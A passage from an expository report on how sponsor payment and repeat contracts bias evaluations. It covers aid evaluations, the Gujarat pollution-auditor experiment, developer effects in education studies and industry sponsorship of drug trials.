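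The ministry's evaluations offer another possible sign of collusion. Evaluators rated implementation, which is the manager's job, at least satisfactory in 72 percent of projects, but external conditions in only 61 percent. They may have blamed circumstances to spare the manager, or managers may simply have done better than the conditions they worked in. Michaelowa and Borrmann expected evaluators to shift blame this way less often at the World Bank, where they arrive after a project has finished, and the Bank's overall scores for itself and for borrowers were almost the same. On narrower criteria, however, the Bank's supervision was satisfactory in 75 percent of projects and the borrower's implementation in only 66 percent, a gap nearly as large as the ministry's.

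Michaelowa and Borrmann acknowledge that the agencies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. That would require changing how evaluators get their work while keeping everything else the same.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Economists did almost exactly this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

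The system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the area, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the required measurements.

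Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system. The treatment group had four new rules:

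- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report concluded.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about 10 days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same spot.
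- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. These visits gave the researchers a benchmark for both groups.

#### False reports of compliance

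Auditors under the old system rarely reported a violation. Only 7 percent of their readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, compared with 59 percent of the back-checks. Auditors seem to have aimed for a number just below the limit. Seventy-three percent of their particle readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks.

The next table covers all the pollutants and is calculated from Duflo and colleagues' main regression.

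| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Falsely reported as compliant | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new arrangement removed about four-fifths of the false reports. About 30 percent of plants filed no audit in a typical year, which could have distorted the comparison. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimated reduction fell from 23 percentage points to 19. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new rules still reported 39 percent of their particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of readings in the back-checks.

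The same audit firms reported differently under the new arrangement, so an influx of better auditors does not explain the result. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms' readings with the back-checks, the estimate was in the same direction but not statistically significant. For the most part, then, the auditors' reporting depended on how they got the job and who paid them rather than on how honest they were by nature.

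#### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

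The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, probably because more accurate reports put them at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases just above the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases at over ten times the limit.

#### Which of the new rules worked

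All the treatment plants got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show which rule made the difference. Two results suggest that accuracy pay and back-checks helped. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend, while reports under the old system stayed flat. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they thought someone might check those too. But the researchers did not randomize either the pay change or the back-checks, so other explanations remain possible.

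Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee and still make up the readings. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, even an honest auditor would struggle to do the job properly. A sponsor that copies only the flat fee is unlikely to get the same result.

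The old system already had two of the protections from the renewal example. Each audit team could serve up to 15 plants, so auditors had many clients, and the three-year limit stopped them from keeping the same plant indefinitely. Neither protection helped much, because almost every plant wanted a compliant reading, and an auditor known for leniency could quickly replace a lost client. In a separate study, however, the same researchers found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

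#### Applying the result to program evaluation

A second team can check a pollution reading by measuring again a few days later, but most program evaluations have no true value to check against. A second team could catch invented data by repeating some of the interviews or recounting attendance records. It would be harder to check whether the evaluator chose a fair comparison group or was right to call a modest gain a success. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be difficult for the same reason.

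Assigning evaluators centrally and paying them from a common pool would be easier to copy, including for evaluations of AI models. The experiment is strong evidence that such arrangements can matter, but the size of its effect probably does not carry over to program evaluation. Many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have made up numbers, whereas a biased program evaluator is more likely to favor the sponsor on questions with no single right answer.

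### Repeat contracts among program evaluators

If the hope of renewal biases program evaluators, their reports should be more favorable when the same sponsor might hire them again. A good test would follow evaluators through several contracts and compare their findings with those of newcomers who judged similar programs. Evidence of this kind appears very scarce.

The British survey of academics comes closest to a direct test. The LSE GV314 Group reasoned that if experienced researchers had learned to please the government, officials would trust them and leave them alone. Among the 103 academics with more than five government contracts, 84 percent did not complain of too much contact with officials during the research, compared with 80 percent of those with two to five contracts and 71 percent of those on their first.

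The differences were not statistically significant, and only 21 academics were on their first contract. If two more of them had been content with the amount of contact, their figure would have been 81 percent. The measure is also only indirectly related to capture. Officials may leave experienced researchers alone because they are competent, and the comparison does not show whether experienced researchers wrote more favorable reports.

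Verhoye (2023), in *Exploring the Ecology of Evaluation Contract Work in the United States*, studied evaluation contracts from the US Department of Health and Human Services between 2008 and 2022. Larger firms were more likely to win new contracts than small firms or universities. According to earlier work that Verhoye describes, a small number of buyers and main providers in the American market as a whole depend on each other. An evaluator in such a market may have several contracts and still depend on very few clients. Verhoye did not examine whether this dependence affected any evaluation findings.

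Repeat work can also make evaluations better. In *Improving Quality*, Lloyd and Schatz (2015) reviewed studies of what makes a good commissioned evaluation. Evaluators who worked for the Australian aid program said that follow-up work let them see how the client had used their reports, which helped them improve later ones. A rule against rehiring would remove that chance to learn. However, the evaluators had an obvious interest in being rehired, and nobody tested whether their later reports were better.

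#### Skills and fees

The same review also covers whom to hire. A study of 340 evaluations for the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) found that reports were significantly higher in quality when the team included an evaluation specialist. In the Australian study, evaluation skills mattered more than knowledge of the sector or the country. A commissioner can therefore hire from outside the small circle of experts who make their living in one field and may not want to offend its main funders.

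The Australian study covered 87 evaluations and found that those with more working days, especially days in the field, tended to be better. The extra days may not be the whole reason, since larger budgets may go to evaluations that managers take more seriously. But Michaelowa and Borrmann's model and the Gujarat experiment suggest that a low fee can do harm. An evaluator with too few days has to rely on the project manager for contacts and documents, and an auditor whose fee does not cover the measurements is tempted to skip them.

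Long lists of questions have a similar effect. Lloyd and Schatz describe Norwegian aid evaluations whose terms of reference contained 22 to 29 questions. The evaluators had to spread their time thinly and could concentrate on whichever questions were easiest to answer. Questions about a program's impact, which are the most likely to produce bad news, are rarely the easiest.

### Fee dependence and rotation in finance

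Finance has the same conflict of interest, because companies usually choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, and many also pay the agencies that rate their debt. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. We would expect this if dependence on fees affects judgment, although the agencies may also have used different methods.

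In the other study, Griffin and Tang (2011) found that a rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team responsible for the business side. As with the Australian consultants, the same organization paid for both sets of judgments, so the difference probably came from which part of it the reviewers answered to.

Mandatory rotation, which requires a company to change its auditor after a set number of years, is the most direct way to limit long relationships. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission spoke in favor of it when Congress was preparing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress left it out and created a new body to oversee auditors instead. The Gujarat system had a form of rotation, and its poor record suggests that changing auditors achieves little if the client can choose another lenient one.

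Rotation also has a drawback, because a new auditor has to learn a company's books and may have to rely on the company's explanations until then. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest that assignments of more than one year may work better in complex settings. The same applies to evaluating a program with many sites or unusual records, where a new evaluator is likely to need more of the project manager's help.

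A single multi-year contract with no renewal would avoid some of this conflict. The evaluator would have time to learn the program and could not lose a renewal by reporting unfavorable results. The evaluator would also need protection from cancellation after an unfavorable interim report, because a sponsor that can cancel the contract halfway has almost as much power as one that can decline to renew it. But giving up the right to cancel would make it harder for the sponsor to remove an evaluator who does poor work.

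## Choosing outcome measures in education studies

The auditors in Gujarat reported false numbers, which a second team could catch by measuring again. A company that studies its own school program often chooses the test, so it can get a flattering result without reporting any false numbers.

American companies have a commercial reason to want such results. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 (ESSA), the main federal law on schools, gave effectiveness research more influence over what schools buy. According to The Hechinger Report, a nonprofit education newsroom, low-achieving schools with disadvantaged students must choose programs with positive results from rigorous tests to get federal improvement funds. The law ranks evidence in four tiers, and companies advertise their programs' rank. Lexia, which sells reading programs, has a web page called *Does It Work?* that promotes products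 that "consistently meet" the standard for strong evidence, with effect sizes of up to 0.78 SD.

The US Department of Education launched the What Works Clearinghouse in 2002 to help educators choose among such programs. Its reviewers collect studies that compare students who used a program with students who did not, check each study's quality and publish ratings. The collection is incomplete, and reviewers cannot include studies that companies never released.

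### The developer effect

Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, used the Clearinghouse's data to estimate the developer effect, which is what education researchers call the sponsor effect when a program's maker conducts or funds the study. They counted a study as a developer study if the program's inventor, its distributor or an employee of either took part in the research, or if the company paid an outside researcher to do it. Some reports did not disclose who had paid, so Wolf often had to ask the researchers. Any developer study still misclassified as independent would make the gap between the two groups' effect sizes look smaller than it is.

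A draft of the paper covered 169 reading and math studies going back to 1984, including 73 developer studies and 96 independent ones. The average effect was 70 percent larger in the developer studies than in the independent ones. This could be because companies with good programs are the ones that pay for studies. The two groups might also have studied different kinds of programs or students. Tutoring usually produces larger gains than a curriculum for a whole class, for example, and younger children tend to gain more than older ones.

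Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared studies of the same program. The draft included 18 programs with both developer and independent studies. In the published version, developer studies found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies of the same program (1.8 in the draft), after adjusting for other features of the studies. If independent studies of a program found an effect of 0.10 SD, we would expect the developer's studies to find about 0.17. This within-program gap is stronger evidence than the overall gap because differences in quality between programs cannot explain it.

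The program may actually have worked better in the developer's studies, because the company provided help or recruited schools that were keen to take part. Outside reading and math, the systematic review *Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization* similarly found larger reductions in bullying when a program's developer was involved in the evaluation, and suggested better delivery as one possible reason.

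Eighteen programs is also a small sample. The figure of 1.7 combines companies that did their own research with companies that hired an outsider, so it does not measure how much hiring an outsider helps.

Robert Slavin, who co-wrote this paper and several others below, also had a stake in the findings. Education Next's *Robert Slavin* lists him as chairman of the Success for All Foundation, which promotes its own school program. Evidence that competitors' studies exaggerate their results could help that program, although stricter standards would apply to it too.

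### Tests that match the lessons

An invented example shows how the choice of test can create an effect. Two groups of classes spend a term on science. Both study the same three topics, and then each studies a fourth that the other skips. Students answer 70 percent of questions correctly on a topic they have studied and 40 percent on one they have not. The standard deviation of the scores is 6 points.

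| Questions on the test | Program classes | Comparison classes | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 on the shared topics | 21 correct | 21 correct | 0 |
| The same 30, plus 10 on the program's extra topic | 28 correct | 25 correct | +0.50 SD |
| The same 30, plus 10 on the comparison classes' extra topic | 25 correct | 28 correct | −0.50 SD |

Every score in the table is accurate, and both groups have learned equally well. The program's maker can report a large effect just by picking the second test.

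*Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews* (Slavin and Madden, 2009) describes a study of Daisy Quest, a computer program that teaches young children to hear the separate sounds in words. One group used Daisy Quest, another used math and drawing software, and a third learned the same content as Daisy Quest from a teacher, without computers. All three groups took tests of that content. Daisy Quest had an effect of +0.85 SD compared with the children who weren't taught that content, but −0.46 SD compared with the children who learned it from a teacher.

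The children did learn from the software, so the +0.85 is real. But it would mislead a school deciding whether to buy the software or leave the job to its teachers. Both comparisons used the same tests, so nobody can judge whether a test is fair without knowing what the comparison group was learning.

Slavin and Madden looked for the same problem in other studies that the Clearinghouse had accepted by early 2008. They distinguished tests that were fair to both groups from tests that covered content only the program group had learned or used a format only that group had practiced. In three of the five math studies that used both kinds, the two kinds showed effects in opposite directions. The Clearinghouse still averaged the two results. Its leaders argued that tests match lessons to varying degrees and that nobody could draw a clear line. Slavin and Madden replied that a few simple rules are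 usually enough to tell the two kinds apart. They also warned, six years before ESSA, that if the ratings became important, companies might commission studies that relied mainly on tests favoring the program group.

Later researchers sorted tests by who wrote them, which is easier to establish. In HuffPost, Slavin reported Marta Pellegrini's analysis of all the reading and math studies that the Clearinghouse had accepted. He added that a test can be reliable and valid in the usual sense and still be unfair. A test is reliable if its scores are consistent, and valid if they agree with other tests of the same skill. A test of one program's word list could easily be both.

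*Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2024) uses data from outside the Clearinghouse. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 54 effects from 32 randomized trials in many countries.

| Average effect size (SD) | Tests matched to the program or written by its researchers or developer | Independent tests | Gap |
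|---|---|---|---|
| Slavin and Madden, 7 math studies | 0.45 | −0.03 | 0.48 |
| Slavin and Madden, 10 reading studies | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Pellegrini, reading and math studies | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Gilbert and Soland, 32 trials | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The gap is largest in Slavin and Madden's figures, probably because they chose tests of material that the comparison group had never learned. Tests made by researchers do not always have that flaw.

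Programs evaluated with homemade tests might also differ in other ways from those evaluated with independent tests. Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) checked for such differences in 373 Clearinghouse studies with 1,553 effect sizes (counts from EdCentral's summary). They concluded that the larger effects on homemade tests were not due to better delivery, weaker study designs, or differences in the programs or students. When they compared tests within the same study, the gap was 0.24 to 0.32 SD, according to Gilbert and Soland. The two kinds of test also seemed to measure mostly different things, so a school that has to raise state test scores learns little from a gain on a homemade test.

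#### Inside the tests

Gilbert and Soland looked at individual test questions. A program that makes children better readers in general should raise scores on most questions by a similar amount, while one that mainly teaches the material on the test should produce very large gains on a few. Effects did vary more from question to question on researchers' own tests (standard deviation 0.20) than on independent tests (0.10).

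But allowing for this variation reduced the gap between the two kinds of test only from 0.14 to 0.12 SD, so most of it remains unexplained. The effect on a single question can also be far larger than the average effect on the test. On one first-grade vocabulary test, the average effect was about 0.5 SD, but the effect on the word "settle" was more than 3 SD, even though the program's lessons reportedly did not teach that word directly.

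These results are tentative. Few of the trials had question-level data from both kinds of test, so Gilbert and Soland were mostly comparing different studies. When they adjusted for the subject tested, the gap fell to 0.08 SD and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero.

A narrow spread of test scores can also inflate an effect size. A gain of 3 points is 0.25 SD if the standard deviation is 12, but 0.50 SD if it is 6. Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, studied reading programs in low- and middle-income countries. On researcher-designed tests, one more correct answer equaled between 0.08 and 0.80 SD. When many children in the comparison group cannot read a single word, their scores bunch at zero, and even a small gain can look large. Only 23 percent of the papers reported both the effect size and the raw gain,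 which readers need to notice this inflation.

None of this research isolates the effect of sponsorship. Academics with no financial stake in a program also write their own tests, often because they care about a skill that standard tests cover poorly. Custom tests are a plausible cause of the developer effect, but the published figures do not show how much of the 1.7 ratio they account for.

### Excluded students and small samples

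Leaving out some students can also produce a favorable result. At a 2019 conference, the reading specialist Timothy Shanahan described a study that dropped struggling students from the program group if they did not finish the program, while the comparison group kept its weak readers and their low scores. According to The Hechinger Report, Wolf found a developer study that had removed some students from the program group after random assignment.

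If a program has no effect and scores follow a bell curve, dropping the lowest-scoring tenth of the program group and nobody from the comparison group will produce an apparent effect of about 0.20 SD. Researchers can prevent this by analysing all students in the groups to which they were originally assigned, whether or not they finished. The evidence that developers drop low scorers selectively more often than others do consists of examples, which do not show how common the practice is.

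Small samples are a better-documented problem. Cheung and Slavin (2016) analysed 645 studies of reading, math and science programs and found effects roughly twice as large in small trials as in large ones, according to the abstract in the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes*. Effects were also about twice as large when the experimenters made the tests, and when the study was published as an article.

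A small sample does not favor the program by itself, because chance pushes results down as often as up. It does make selective reporting more profitable. When researchers randomly assign individual students to two equal groups, the standard error of the effect size is roughly:

standard error = 2 / √(number of students)

When students are split evenly between treatment and control groups, the standard error of the estimated effect is 0.20 SD with 100 students and 0.04 SD with 2,500. A company that runs five trials of a program with no effect and releases only the best result can expect to report an effect of about 0.23 SD with 100 students per trial, but only about 0.05 SD with 2,500.

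Small trials might also find larger effects for innocent reasons. Researchers can visit every classroom in a small trial and help any teacher who is struggling, which is impossible across a hundred schools. In a 2018 analysis of the Clearinghouse, Neitzel and colleagues concluded that neither this extra support nor publication bias fully explained why effects shrank as samples grew.

Straight Talk on Evidence describes how a much larger trial overturned an earlier study's promising result for the reading program CRISS. The new trial randomly assigned 38 schools with 2,338 fifth graders and used an independent reading test. The developer of CRISS trained the teachers and supported them throughout, so a lack of support is unlikely to explain the disappointing result.

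### How companies shelve results

Independent researchers usually have a government or foundation funder who expects a report, even if the results are disappointing. A company that pays for its own study can choose not to release it. Wolf told The Hechinger Report that developers are probably more likely to "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away."

Wolf and colleagues report some evidence that developers are more likely than independent researchers to withhold disappointing findings. A company can also release a study but omit the outcomes that did not improve, which is harder to spot because a report exists. The evidence for both practices is indirect because researchers can find signs of missing results in the pattern of published ones, but rarely have a list of every trial a company ran. Trial registration in education is still fairly new.

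Jacob notes in *A Framework for Learning From Null Results* that around half of the Clearinghouse's randomized trials in math and literacy found no significant effect. Jacob still thinks it likely that a substantial number of unfavorable studies never reached the collection. By contrast, studies that the federal government commissions appear regardless of their results.

### Trials that publish every result

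The National Center for Education Evaluation (NCEE), part of the US Department of Education, and the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity in England, commission trials from independent evaluators. Both settle the measures and analyses in advance, avoid tests that match a program too closely, and publish all their results.

*Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) analysed 141 of these trials, 82 from the EEF and 59 from the NCEE, with more than 1.2 million students. The average effect was 0.06 SD, or 0.04 SD with more weight on the more precise trials. For comparison, American students gain about 0.23 SD on standardized reading tests between fifth and sixth grade. Only 23 percent of the trials found a significantly positive effect. The largest effect was 0.74 SD, slightly below the highest figure that Lexia advertises.

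A well-known synthesis of earlier education research found an average effect of 0.40 SD, almost seven times the average in the 141 trials. Sponsorship cannot account for all of that difference, because a developer effect of 1.7 is far too small and the earlier research included work by academics as well as companies. Even the independent tests in Pellegrini's analysis showed an average effect of 0.19 SD, three times the average in the trials.

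Lortie-Forgues and Inglis discuss several other reasons why the average effect in their trials might be lower than in earlier studies. Their trials were all randomized, and Cheung and Slavin had found an average effect of 0.16 SD in randomized studies compared with 0.23 SD in others. Large trials with varied students, broad tests and an active comparison group also tend to find smaller effects. Some of the programs may have rested on unreliable research, and others may have been too hard for ordinary schools to deliver. Any of these would lower the average even if every evaluator in the earlier studies had been honest.

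The NCEE also had some stake in the results, because it tested programs that the US government had initiated. Its trials still had the same average effect as the EEF's. We would expect this if fixed measures and guaranteed publication limit a sponsor's influence, although the two organizations tested different programs.

The EEF's trials suggest that part of the developer effect may be real, because a developer's help may well improve results. Trials under ideal conditions had an average effect of 0.05 SD, compared with 0.01 SD for trials under more ordinary conditions, where developers oversaw the programs less closely. Both kinds had independent evaluators and guaranteed publication, so unpublished results cannot explain the difference, although differences between the programs might.

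These trials have their own serious weakness, which is imprecise estimates. The average confidence interval was 0.30 SD wide, so a typical trial with an estimate of 0.06 SD could not rule out a small harm (−0.09 SD) or a gain of almost a year's progress (0.21 SD). Lortie-Forgues and Inglis judged 40 percent of the trials uninformative. The Education Endowment Foundation responded in *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?* that the two researchers had recorded only each trial's headline attainment result.

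Precision has not improved much since then. Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, added EEF trials published through 2025 and found that the intervals had not narrowed appreciably. They recommend that researchers use most experiments to test theories about learning and measure outcomes with tests closely matched to the skill, because such tests detect effects more easily. That is a good reason to use matched tests, but the resulting effect sizes would not be comparable with those from broad tests. A school choosing between two programs would still need results from a test that neither program's developer wrote and that covers what its students would otherwise be learning.

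## Choosing comparisons and analyses in health studies

There is more research on sponsorship in health than in aid or education, and most of it is about drug trials. An education company can choose a test that makes its product look good, but a drug company that runs a trial can also choose the rival treatment, the doses, the patients and the length of the trial.

The broadest summary comes from Cochrane, an international organization that publishes reviews of medical evidence. The latest version of its review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), includes 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

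The review reports risk ratios, each being the share of sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on effectiveness | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Favorable conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
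| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

If half of the independent studies had favorable results on effectiveness, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 percent of the sponsored ones did. The figure for harms is too imprecise to be useful.

Reviewers usually judge a trial with a standard checklist for risk of bias. It covers how researchers assigned patients to groups, whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment, how many patients dropped out, and whether the report left out planned outcomes. Sponsored trials did no worse on any of these points, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of the treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there was an industry bias the standard checks could not explain. An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), had reached much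 the same result. None of the 13 studies it found on research methods judged company-funded research to be of poorer quality.

A good score on a checklist can therefore give false reassurance. *Reviewing ecosystems of evidence* describes an overview of research on vaping among young people in which the only systematic review to earn a "high" confidence rating had clear links to a tobacco multinational. But a good score may also be deserved. Companies may design trials in ways that the checklist does not cover, or may test better products.

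### Design choices that favor a sponsor

*Blowback* (House, 2006) describes how drug companies got the results they wanted from trials that were still randomized and blinded. Ernest House, an evaluation specialist, feared that the same methods would spread to studies of schools and social programs. A later essay, *Evaluation's Conflicted Future* (2013), lists 14 sources of bias. Many of House's examples come from newspapers and from Marcia Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a critic of the industry. The examples show that companies have used these methods, but not how often.

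**Comparator.** A placebo is usually easier to beat than another drug. House reports that 77 percent of new drugs were slight variations on existing ones, and many of these might beat a placebo without being any better than what doctors already prescribed. Placebo trials are a legitimate way to show whether a drug works at all, but they don't help a doctor choose between two drugs. *Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a study of trials in the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, found that less than a quarter of them used an active treatment as the comparison. House recommends comparing new drugs with those already in use, and adding a placebo group if there is doubt about the old drug.

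A company can favor its own drug by testing a high dose of it against a low dose of a rival. Pfizer compared 80 mg of its cholesterol drug Lipitor with 40 mg of a competitor, Pravachol, though the difference in dose doesn't prove the comparison was unfair, because the two drugs are not equivalent milligram for milligram. AstraZeneca's heartburn drug Nexium is a clearer case, because the company developed it from the active ingredient of its older drug Prilosec. In four trials comparing the two, AstraZeneca used higher doses of Nexium, and Nexium looked like an improvement.

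Testing a drug on younger patients can make it look safer, because younger people generally have fewer side effects. In trials of one group of anti-inflammatory drugs, only 2 percent of the patients were over 65, although the companies aimed these drugs at older people.

**Follow-up time.** Companies test blood pressure drugs for a few months, but patients take them for life. Harm can also be missed when a study stops counting it too soon. In a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx, some patients dropped out because the drug was making them ill. According to House, Merck counted their heart attacks and strokes only if these happened within 14 days of dropping out. The education study that removed struggling students from the program group had the same flaw, because it also left out bad results from the group being tested.

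A trial can measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure, instead of an outcome patients care about, such as stroke. Surrogates give quicker answers, but a drug can improve one without making anyone healthier. *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* (2024) discusses a survey of trials in three major medical journals, which found that company-funded trials more often used a surrogate as the main outcome, used a placebo and had positive results. They were also more likely to be blinded and to have results in the public registry.

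#### One drug, four trials

An invented example shows how much these choices can matter. A new drug and an old one each help 50 percent of patients. At half the usual dose, the old drug helps 40 percent, and a placebo helps 30 percent. The company can run any of four trials, each with 400 patients per group and sound randomization and blinding.

| Comparison group | True advantage of the new drug | Chance of a favorable result |
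|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 20 points | Over 99% |
| Old drug at half dose | 10 points | About 80% |
| Old drug at full dose, testing whether the new drug is better | 0 points | 2.5% |
| Old drug at full dose, testing whether the new drug is at most 10 points worse | 0 points | About 80% |

In the first three rows, a result is favorable if the new drug does significantly better. The last row describes a noninferiority trial, which tests only whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Such a trial can make sense if the new drug is cheaper or safer. But with a margin of 10 percentage points, a drug that helped 47 percent of patients, compared with 50 percent for the old one, would still pass about half the time.

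The choice of patients can hide harm in the same way. Suppose the new drug causes serious side effects in 2 percent of patients under 65 and 10 percent of older ones. If 2 percent of the trial's patients are over 65, about 2.2 percent of patients in the trial will have serious side effects. If 60 percent of the eventual users are over 65, the rate among users will be 6.8 percent.

*Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (2015) analysed 319 trials from 2011 that compared active treatments directly. Companies funded 57 trials designed to show noninferiority or equivalence, and 55 of them got the desired result. Only three of the 182 company-funded trials involved sponsors with truly opposed interests, so few had the protection against rigging that rival sponsors should provide.

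Having outsiders analyze the data might reduce the sponsor's influence, though the evidence is weak. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the sponsor in 93 percent of trials in which only company analysts handled the data and 87 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Outside analysts also have to work with the comparator, doses and outcomes the sponsor has already chosen.

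### The same drugs under different sponsors

Companies could reply to the Cochrane review that they have good reason to test only the drugs most likely to succeed, because a late-stage trial costs about $35 million on average. Sponsored trials would then have better results even if all of them were fair.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, tested this reply by looking at drugs for depression and psychosis. Several trials often compare the same two drugs, or the same drug and a placebo, but have different funders. For example, Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

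A drug counted as sponsored if its maker or marketer had funded the trial or had certain other ties to it, such as an employee among its authors. Oostrom then calculated, for each pair of treatments:

sponsor effect = drug's lead when sponsored − drug's lead when not sponsored

Trials of the antidepressant paroxetine illustrate the method. In trials that involved the drug's maker, 47 percent of patients on paroxetine improved, compared with 31 percent on a placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25 percent improved on paroxetine and 23 percent on a placebo, a lead of 2 points. The sponsor effect for this pair is the difference between the two leads, or 14 points.

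Across 509 published trials, sponsorship increased a drug's advantage by 0.17 SD, about half the average advantage of 0.35 SD. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective treatment in its trial. The 0.17 SD is not comparable with the effect sizes in education, because Oostrom's standard deviation measures variation in average results between treatment groups, while the education figures use variation among individual students.

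#### What remains of the reply

Oostrom found that the companies' reply is partly true. They do tend to fund trials of more effective drugs, and they also tend to choose weaker competitors. Both tendencies raise the share of favorable results in a broad comparison like Cochrane's, but neither can explain the 0.17 SD, because that figure comes from comparing trials of the same drug against the same competitor.

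Trials sponsored by different companies provide further evidence against the reply that sponsors get favorable results because they pick the better drug. If each of two companies finds that its own drug beats the other's, they cannot both have picked the better one. Among pairs of treatments that only companies had tested, the sponsor effect was 0.25 SD, although this estimate is imprecise.

However, the same-drug method holds the comparator fixed, so the 0.17 SD leaves out whatever a sponsor gains by choosing a weak competitor. A doctor who subtracted this sponsor effect from every company trial would still see too many comparisons with weak competitors.

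Timing could also explain part of the effect. A drug may reach the market partly because of lucky results in early trials, which are mostly sponsored, and then look worse in later ones. When Oostrom used only trials published after approval, the effect fell to about 0.15 SD, and to 0.10 SD when larger trials counted for more. Antidepressants account for most of the result, and the estimate for antipsychotics alone was too imprecise to rule out zero. In these trials, doctors score patients' symptoms on rating scales, which leaves more room for judgment than a laboratory test.

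#### How much selective publication explains

Part of the sponsor effect arises because trials with poor results go unpublished. In Oostrom's data, which included 77 unpublished trials, good results for sponsored drugs were much more likely to be published than poor ones, and this difference was smaller for unsponsored drugs.

Many more trials were probably missing altogether. Oostrom found 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 but had results for only 23 percent of them, suggesting that roughly four trials existed for each one with known results. The share of the sponsor effect that selective publication explains depends on what the missing trials would have shown.

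| Assumption about missing trials | Share of the sponsor effect explained |
|---|---|
| Only the known unpublished trials are missing from the published record | About 20% |
| Each known unpublished trial represents four trials | About 50% |
| Each trial in the whole sample represents four, and the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones | About 90% |

Oostrom concludes that selective publication explains most of the effect. The 90 percent estimate depends on a strong assumption, though, because it counts each known unpublished trial 19 times. The 20 percent estimate uses real results, but it is probably too low because nobody has found all the missing trials. The sponsor effect shrank after 2005, when leading journals began to require advance registration, which fits Oostrom's explanation.

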